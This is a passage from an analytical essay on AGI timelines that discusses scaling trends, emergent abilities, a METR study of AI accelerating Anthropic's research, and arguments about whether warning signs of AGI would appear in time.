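This makes some jumps easier to predict, but they can still have sudden effects. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Small differences in reliability matter even more in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 1,000-step job successfully about 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99.99% increases that to about 90%. Gradual gains in reliability could therefore make AI useful for long projects quite suddenly.

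Later research suggests that the choice of measure explains only some of the jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it leapt, fell as models grew, or followed no clear trend. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better measures remove some but not all of this irregularity. Loss predicts ability well, even across different network designs, as long as the training data stays the same. But developers often change the data, which helps explain why a forecast of the loss may not predict ability well.

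Chance during training may account for some of the rest. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks repeatedly from different random starting values. On some tasks, a network either learned the skill or largely failed to, with few results in between, even when performance was scored with smooth measures. Suppose the share of successful runs rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as networks get larger. A developer who trains only one network of each size might see only failures and then a sudden success. Zhao and colleagues also found that the split between success and failure appears well before most runs succeed, so training smaller networks repeatedly might reveal that an ability is on its way.

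Some apparent jumps may come from skills other than the one being tested. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports an argument that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Improvement in these two skills could raise scores on many tests at once. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even in very small networks. The results of *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) are also consistent with abrupt changes, but the study covers too few models to settle the question.

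All of this concerns single tasks, but AGI requires many. If different abilities emerge at different model sizes, their jumps will largely average out. Overall performance would jump only if many tasks depended on the same missing ability.

### The recent trend lines

The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024 and has shown no clear jump since. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index therefore kept roughly the same pace during 2026, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that February.

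Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons, at a 50% success rate, of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR's January figures show a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months.

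The horizons have clearly been growing faster, but METR can no longer tell whether a jump has happened. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model that could do 100-hour tasks might get a similar result. In November, METR and Anthropic found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so the growth in horizons may have sped up again since these figures.

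Forecasters have often been too quick to expect a slowdown. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Redwood Research roughly halved its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years, and expected METR's horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, they would have roughly doubled by February 2026, but they more than tripled. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that progress would level off. The next model scored far above their forecast.

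Alexander agrees that every exponential trend must end, but says that knowing this doesn't help predict when. When nobody understands a trend, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Assuming the age of scaling began in 2019, he calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

### How soon could a new method come?

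Alexander applied the same rule to new methods in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that AGI could be near even if language models can't become AGI.

His figures imply a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given kind, then:

chance of the next one within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

The formula follows from the assumption that today is a random point in the wait between two breakthroughs. In that case, there is a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the wait. If nine years are then three-quarters of the wait or more, at most three years remain. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gives a 25% chance of an equally important method within three years:

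3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25%

The chance reaches 50% after nine years and 75% after 27. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

The result depends heavily on which breakthroughs count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes multi-layer networks in 1967 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The formula gives about a 5% chance of an equally big advance within the next three years when counting from 1967, and 60% when counting from 2024. A forecaster must first decide how big an advance AGI needs, which is much of what people disagree about.

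The formula also gives absurd results soon after a breakthrough, because it assumes that today is a random moment. One month after a breakthrough as rare as the transformer, it gives a 92% chance of another within a year. The formula is more sensible after nine years, but people can also look at how many researchers are working on alternatives and how well those alternatives perform, which is better evidence than the date alone.

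Alexander thinks such evidence points to a shorter wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI itself will increasingly help. New ideas may be harder to find, though he expects the extra researchers to make up for this. But he also says that companies won't risk pursuing new methods while language models still benefit from scaling. If so, most of the extra researchers may be improving the current method, and its success could delay a successor. He expects companies to turn to existing proposals once scaling stops working, which assumes that one of them will be good enough.

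Even a method as important as the transformer might not supply what AGI needs. If only half of such methods would, the 25% chance of getting one within three years becomes about a 12% chance of getting one that does. That is still too high to dismiss, so Alexander is right that needing a new method doesn't mean AGI is far off. But it is much weaker support for his further claim that needing one might cause no significant delay.

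### How quickly could developers scale it up?

After a discovery, developers still have to turn the new method into a powerful system. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. Alexander says most of this time went on scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new method in 2030, he expects any leading company to be able to use it quickly to train a model the size of a human brain. This is the compute overhang argument again, applied to large companies.

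The results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support him. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of computing. Switching to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, or about 72% of the total gain measured in doublings. One idea therefore produced most of the improvement, but its benefits grew over six years as developers built larger machines. Because those machines now exist, a similar idea could deliver much of its benefit at once.

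But such an idea is hard to recognise in small experiments, and a company with dozens of rival proposals couldn't give each one a large training run. Researchers can still learn from small experiments by comparing how quickly each method improves as networks grow, which is how Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage. They already knew which design had won, though, and extrapolating from small networks is risky.

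Developers also have to learn how to scale a method. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger networks, with a smaller increase in training data. In 2022, another team found that networks and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Five years after the transformer's invention, developers were still making a basic mistake in how they scaled it, partly because the early experiments had been too small. More chips would help them find such a mistake sooner, but they would still have to run the larger experiments first.

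Small improvements may not add up as expected either. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency from several innovations combined, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the gains from each. Tricks developed for language models may likewise add less to a new method because they overlap with its strengths, or may not work with it at all.

Scaling up a new method would therefore skip what was the slowest step, building data centres, because they already exist. The remaining work could take months if the method fits easily into current systems and its advantage shows in small tests. It could take years if the method needs different chips or a new kind of training data, or if nobody will commit to it until small tests provide strong evidence.

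## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In November 2026, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own AI was probably the main reason. Many forecasters responded by predicting that advanced AI would arrive sooner. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A company can also speed up for a while without starting a self-sustaining loop.

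### How METR measured the pace

METR's researchers studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their report on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw unreleased models' test scores, along with data on computing power, training efficiency and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

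The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

speedup = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The answer was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Put another way, METR says in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

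Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval reflects only the scatter in the scores, while METR also had to judge whether the scores measure the right thing. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far it applies to broader, vaguer ones.

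Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, strongly affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks they rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, which one could argue from public models alone. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speedup of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

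The comparison also depends on what rate of progress counts as normal. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 points a year afterwards. If the company's normal rate was 13 points a year, the speedup is about 1.5 rather than 1.9. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI may be learning faster than other work.

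The estimate may also be too low. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reposts part of METR's report in German, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What caused the acceleration

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It based this estimate partly on how much other causes could explain. Anthropic is using more computing power than before, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think they can account for how long it has lasted. METR believes these other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

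Even with the known causes ruled out, the speedup could have an unknown one, and AI progress has sped up before without AI contributing much to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which came from a new kind of training. A similar improvement in Anthropic's methods could produce much the same graph, so the evidence that AI caused the speedup depends heavily on what METR learned from the company's internal records.

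Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

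Such answers have been badly wrong before. METR (2026) warns that survey respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its early-2025 trial, software developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points on average, believing it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR's later trial probably erred in the other direction. Developers who expected a lot from AI tended not to take part, or left out the tasks where they thought it would help most, because they might have been assigned to do those without it. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which may have put off some developers. Neither trial measured how much AI helps at Anthropic, but together they show that the effect is hard to measure even with an experiment.

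METR had little reason to want this result. Its researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and relies on growing computing power. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely.

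### What Anthropic removed, and why

The terms of the investigation let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress.

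METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. But access to the missing material wouldn't settle everything, because much of it has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he thinks revealing what drives the speedup would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR.

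The second reason is plausible, but it doesn't explain why nobody else can check the evidence in private. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A second group of experts with the same access could also test METR's reasoning without publishing anything sensitive. Until another group does so, METR's report is the considered opinion of a careful and fairly independent group.

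### Does this contradict Anthropic's own figures?

Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion shortly before. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it still found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in that card.

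These statements are easier to reconcile with METR's than they look. METR's factor of two compares today's pace with the past, whereas Anthropic was comparing today's pace with what it would be without AI. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, other causes would have raised the pace by 20% on their own:

pace without AI = 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old pace

speedup due to AI = 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

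A speedup of 1.7 fits both of Anthropic's statements. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.1 for the high end, so METR's evidence doesn't settle whether the company's speedup is above or below two. Each figure may be slightly too low, because AI was already giving some help during the earlier period.

In a separate review published the same day, METR says Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Timing may partly explain the disagreement, since METR had data up to October on models that Anthropic was still training in August.

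Anthropic has promised to take specific steps to protect its models from theft, and to monitor everything in its AI development, by the time AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. She is right if the threshold includes all recent progress, but probably not if it includes only AI's contribution. Anthropic could also argue that one fast year isn't a sustained acceleration. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

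### Why more code isn't the same as more progress

AI companies publish several other measures of automation, but most describe how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of the thinking Claude did, or whether anyone would have written the same code by hand.

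The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that AI coding tools have more than doubled the output of individual researchers. He assumes that the code is as useful as before and no more verbose, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

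A simple version of such an argument treats research output as the square root of code times everything else a researcher does, such as thinking of experiments and interpreting results. If the code increases eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by:

√8 ≈ 2.8 times

If code matters less, the gain is smaller. With an exponent of 1/4 for code instead of 1/2, output rises only 1.7-fold.

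The result would be different if every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, instant coding would at most double their output, and they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that researchers are using code in place of other work or that much of the extra code contributes little. A reader of Kwa's post suspected the second. In his experience, people now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

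Running more experiments can likewise add less progress than expected. Imagine a team that used to test its ten best ideas each month, three of which worked. With AI it tests 80 a month, but the other 70 are ideas it would once have rejected, and only one in 50 of those works. The team now finds about 4.4 improvements a month instead of 3, which is less than 50% more progress from eight times as many experiments. Each experiment also uses computing power that somebody else could have used.

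AI-written code also isn't always as good as its test results suggest. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests weren't good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. Anthropic counts only merged code, which should exclude the worst of it, but reviewers may become less strict when they have eight times as much code to read.

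### Who leads the research

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26%, up from under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to a feedback loop than the share of code written by AI, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models and may overstate their contributions.

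The 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and found that Claude would be leading its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the shape of the curve. Claude would lead 90% of the work in about December 2027 if its share followed a straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August, but by February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same points. Both dates are too early if the last part of the work is much harder than the rest.

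OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The word "intern" is reasonable if it means a useful assistant, but in OpenAI's own data on research tasks, the system still often needs help. By March 2028, the company aims to have an AI system that can advance deep learning research.

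Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. When asked about their recent models, OpenAI's researchers likewise mostly credited people with the main ideas.

### An acceleration that might not sustain itself

AI can speed up research without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, based on reports from Anthropic's engineers, that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, less than the roughly 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop.

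METR's findings suggest that even 9% may be too high, because engineers' reports seem to exaggerate the effect on the company's progress. The index normally rises by about 15 points a year. If AECI uses a similar scale, Anthropic's models gained about 28 points in the year to October. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast by the end of that year and gave no help at the beginning, the gain per point was:

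1.7^(1/28) − 1 ≈ 2%

Even if the whole effect had come with the last ten points, it would be only about 5% per point. This estimate is crude, because it assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, and because Cunningham and colleagues' threshold could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%. But it shows that the pace could double even if the loop would slow down once Anthropic stopped adding staff and computing power.

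AI's contribution could rise sharply once it does more research without human help. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more. It therefore thinks there is a significant risk of even faster progress, but it hasn't found that progress is already self-reinforcing.

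### How forecasters responded

The report surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi himself was less surprised and thinks the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. He puts the observed speedup several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In February, Kwa had published a simple model in which AI would do 99% of AI research in around 2032.

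The AI Futures Project made one of the largest revisions. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect their Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Christiano moved his dates forward in the same month, partly because of METR's findings.

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the substantial assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and the head of Nvidia, the chip company, did not. If there is a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by a given date without a slowdown, then a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it reduces the overall chance to 35%.

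A forecaster who moves this far because of METR's report has to believe that the faster pace will last. How much that belief matters depends on how much work is left. The table gives the time needed to cover the remaining distance under three assumptions about what happens next:

| Work left, in years at the old pace | The pace stays doubled for six months, then returns to normal | The pace stays doubled | The pace starts doubled and doubles again every year |
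|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 9.5 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |

If only three years of work remain, a lasting twofold speedup brings the date forward by 18 months, and further acceleration brings it forward by only another six months. If ten years remain, further acceleration matters much more. People who expect AI to take over research in 2027 therefore need to believe either that little work remains or that the pace will keep rising. METR did not measure how much work remains or what next year's pace will be.

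Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February, and its agents complete more research tasks than they did in the spring, which makes it less likely that Anthropic is unusual. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers all leading developers' public models, rose at roughly its earlier pace in 2026. That may be because the fastest progress is in models that companies haven't released, or because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would speed up its own progress more than the industry's. METR's data can't rule out the catch-up explanation, since the Anthropic models it tracked improved more slowly at first.

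Combined figures can mislead too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the total revenue of the leading companies it includes grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But over that time OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. This source of acceleration will disappear once Anthropic accounts for most of the revenue.

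### How to tell whether it lasts

Another six months of data would help a great deal. AECI should rise by seven or eight points in that time if it returns to its old pace, or by about 14 if it keeps to the new one. Researchers could decide in advance which models to include, then fit both a straight line and an accelerating curve to the existing scores and see which better predicts the new ones. Epoch AI used this kind of test in its own study of acceleration. Setting the rules first would also prevent anyone from choosing a starting date just because the graph bends there.

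Taking the same measurements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including on their unreleased models, would show whether the whole industry has sped up. Ideally, the companies would also share a set of tests that none of them had trained for, with some long, poorly defined projects that people would have to grade. If the pace of progress has doubled only on tasks that a computer can check, the consequences for AGI are much smaller.

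To find out how much AI contributes, a company would need to vary how much researchers use it. Asking some teams to work without AI would probably fail, as METR's later trial did, because the keenest users would avoid taking part. The company could instead randomly assign teams the newest internal model or the previous one, give them equal computing power for experiments, and compare how much each team improved training over several months. Anthropic's staff say the newest model doubles the benefit they got from Mythos 5. If that were true of research as a whole, the difference between the teams should be easy to see.

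The same trial would help show whether the acceleration can continue. If teams with better AI but no extra chips kept finding improvements at a faster rate, AI would be making up for the limited number of experiments they could run. If they soon ran out of useful things to do while waiting for results, more capable AI would add little until more chips were available. Anthropic could run the trial with its current staff and models, but some teams would work more slowly during it.

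## Would warning signs appear in time?

Warning signs help only if something observable happens before AGI arrives, people recognise what it means, and they act on it while they still can. Suppose the first condition has a 90% chance of being met, the second a 50% chance if the first is met, and the third a 50% chance if both are. The chance that a warning leads to timely action is then less than a quarter. People arguing about warning signs often defend one of these conditions and assume the other two.

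### Baumann's missing breakthroughs

In *Thoughts on short timelines*, written in late 2018, Baumann treated the absence of warning signs as evidence against AGI within ten years, because he would expect ground-breaking results all the time if it were that close. The most recent candidate was AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he didn't think even that was exceptional.

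Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability, turns this into a calculation. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near. They think a quiet period has a 20% chance of occurring if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it isn't. After a quiet period, the chance that AGI is near becomes:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

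For a quiet period to lower the estimate from 10% to Baumann's own 1–2%, such a period would have to be roughly 5 to 11 times as likely when AGI is far off as when it is near.

The answer depends heavily on the 20%. If progress speeds up only near the end, the years before AGI could look as quiet as any others. The 20% would then become 80%, and the estimate would stay at 10%. If half the ways AGI could arrive soon involve a late acceleration, the 20% becomes 50% and the estimate falls only to 6.5%. Baumann acknowledged this exception but thought it was unlikely.

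By the same reasoning, a run of breakthroughs would raise the probability from 10% to 31% with the original numbers. Anyone who found the quiet of 2018 reassuring should therefore count the results of 2026 as evidence that AGI is near.

Baumann could also count only the breakthroughs he recognised, and he may have missed one in the seemingly quiet period between AlphaGo's victory and his post. Researchers at Google published the transformer during that period, in 2017. Matthew, the reader who expected AI to pass many impressive tests within a decade, commented that the transformer and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looked like a discontinuous jump.

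Progress toward Baumann's milestone, playing many games well after training on one, was slow at first. Irpan (2020) writes in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that transferring skills between tasks had improved more slowly than he expected, while learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster. Learning from unlabelled data produced GPT-3, which could do many tasks because it had trained on a huge amount of text.

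By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could learn unfamiliar games without instructions. It didn't meet Baumann's test exactly, because it had trained on far more than one game, but it had much of the flexibility he was looking for. Someone who watched only for transfer from a single game would have missed most of the progress that led to this ability.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He accepted that signs might appear, but expected people to keep disputing them until someone had built an AGI.

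He started with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students didn't react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they all see calm faces.

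A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm's main function is to make it socially acceptable to act. He thought AI would produce many warning signs, but none that would do this.

Even leading experts often can't tell how close they are to a breakthrough. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Other people had even less chance of seeing these events coming, because the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed group knows. Four years after the Wrights' first flight, some respected intellectuals still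 said that airplanes were impossible.

Researchers may also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked people how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something a graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five years. But leading researchers' work will always feel difficult to them, because companies hire them to work on hard problems.

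Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, had already heard the essay's historical examples and found its point about tools more useful. Ten tools that each make research 26% more productive make it ten times as productive if their effects multiply. This was one of his reasons for moving the date by which he saw a 50% chance of AGI from 2050 to 2045, and the date for a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035.

Yudkowsky also described a conference at which a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a word like "it" refers to. For example, in "the trophy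 doesn't fit into my bag because it is too large", "it" must be the trophy.

The best score on the Winograd schema test at the time was 50–60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence after he asked the panel to name something that would still be impossible in two years. He argued that anyone who knows what will still be impossible in ten years should find that easy.

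Even an impressive result may be weak evidence that general intelligence is near, because the task could have been easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some people who had expected this to require progress toward general intelligence mostly learned that it didn't.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that people who ignored early signs would respond well to later ones. He borrowed an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people should start preparing immediately. Yudkowsky expected that a society that did nothing with thirty years left would also respond badly with five left.

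### How well the argument holds up

The panel's two answers were better than the story suggests. A comment under *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…* reports that GPT-2 raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for humans. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the two-year forecast about Winograd schemas was probably right. The forecast about dishes was probably right too, since Patel reports that Ege Erdil still lists robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed among his predictions for 2027. Experts can make good short-term forecasts when asked a specific question.

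Yudkowsky's historical examples are also one-sided. People have expected some technologies, such as self-driving cars, much too early, and Yamashita's forecast for computer Go was off by only a year. But Yudkowsky's argument still holds if other people can't tell in advance which expert to believe.

One of Yudkowsky's readers used a die to explain why even a perfect forecaster might get no warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. AGI would be like this if it depended on a single lucky discovery. If it needed ten, the expected wait would start at 200 rolls and fall by 20 with each discovery. People would see AGI getting closer if they knew how many discoveries it needed, but Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't know that.

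Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse their response. This is the best practical reply to Yudkowsky, because people can agree on a response without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

The social pressure to stay calm has also weakened. Common Dreams reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Yudkowsky had expected people to become comfortable saying such things only very shortly before AGI arrived.

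Yet people still disagree, as Yudkowsky predicted. Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. Baumann had expected that if short timelines were correct, nearly everyone would believe in them, apart from a few stubborn professors. By that standard, the remaining disagreement is evidence against early AGI, though by Yudkowsky's it isn't evidence either way.

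### Naming the signs in advance

In 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four signs that would suggest human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The signs were AI that can formulate its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors that can do a wide range of a human doctor's work, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

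Etzioni excluded games like Go from his list of warning signs because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a machine from a person, because he thought a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) welcomed the list as a middle path between treating the danger as immediate and dismissing it.

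Etzioni thought that people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and set limits after one of the canaries died. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that the canaries are useful only if they die close to human-level AI, which leaves little time. It compares his plan to waiting for a local epidemic before funding any preparation for pandemics. Conclusive signs will usually come late, so a good plan has to begin with cheap measures in response to weaker, earlier ones.

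Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to find signs:

1. Experts identify milestones on the way to some major event. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, while psychologists and specialists in animal behaviour describe abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
2. The experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on each other. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
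3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the only path to something important. These are the canaries.

*Artificial Canaries* illustrates the method with bots that try to influence voters. People who run such campaigns might say that voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills that could make bots more convincing. If many of these skills depended on recognising feelings in text, progress on that would be a warning.

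Suppose experts think that lasting memory would let AI manage long projects, learn a company's code and follow a patient's health for years, while better robot hands would help only with housework. A breakthrough in memory would then be a more important warning sign of AGI than one in robot hands.

Unlike surveys that ask only for dates, this method shows why experts disagree. But dependencies between human abilities may not apply to machines. Children can remember last week's events long before they can do research mathematics, whereas AI learned research mathematics without first gaining that kind of memory. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that drawing such a map may require a full research project.

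The map also shows the order of the milestones but not the time between them. A milestone that makes many others possible could give especially little warning, because those others might follow almost at once.

The table shows what had happened by early December 2026 to six signs that people proposed before 2023:

| Proposed sign | Has it occurred? | Did people read it as a sign? |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats the best humans at Go (several people, before 2016) | Yes, in 2016 | Yudkowsky did to some extent, but Baumann and Etzioni did not |
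| Skills transfer between different games or domains (Baumann, 2018) | Largely, though through very broad training instead of training on one game | Some people did, but ARC Prize doesn't regard it as proof of AGI |
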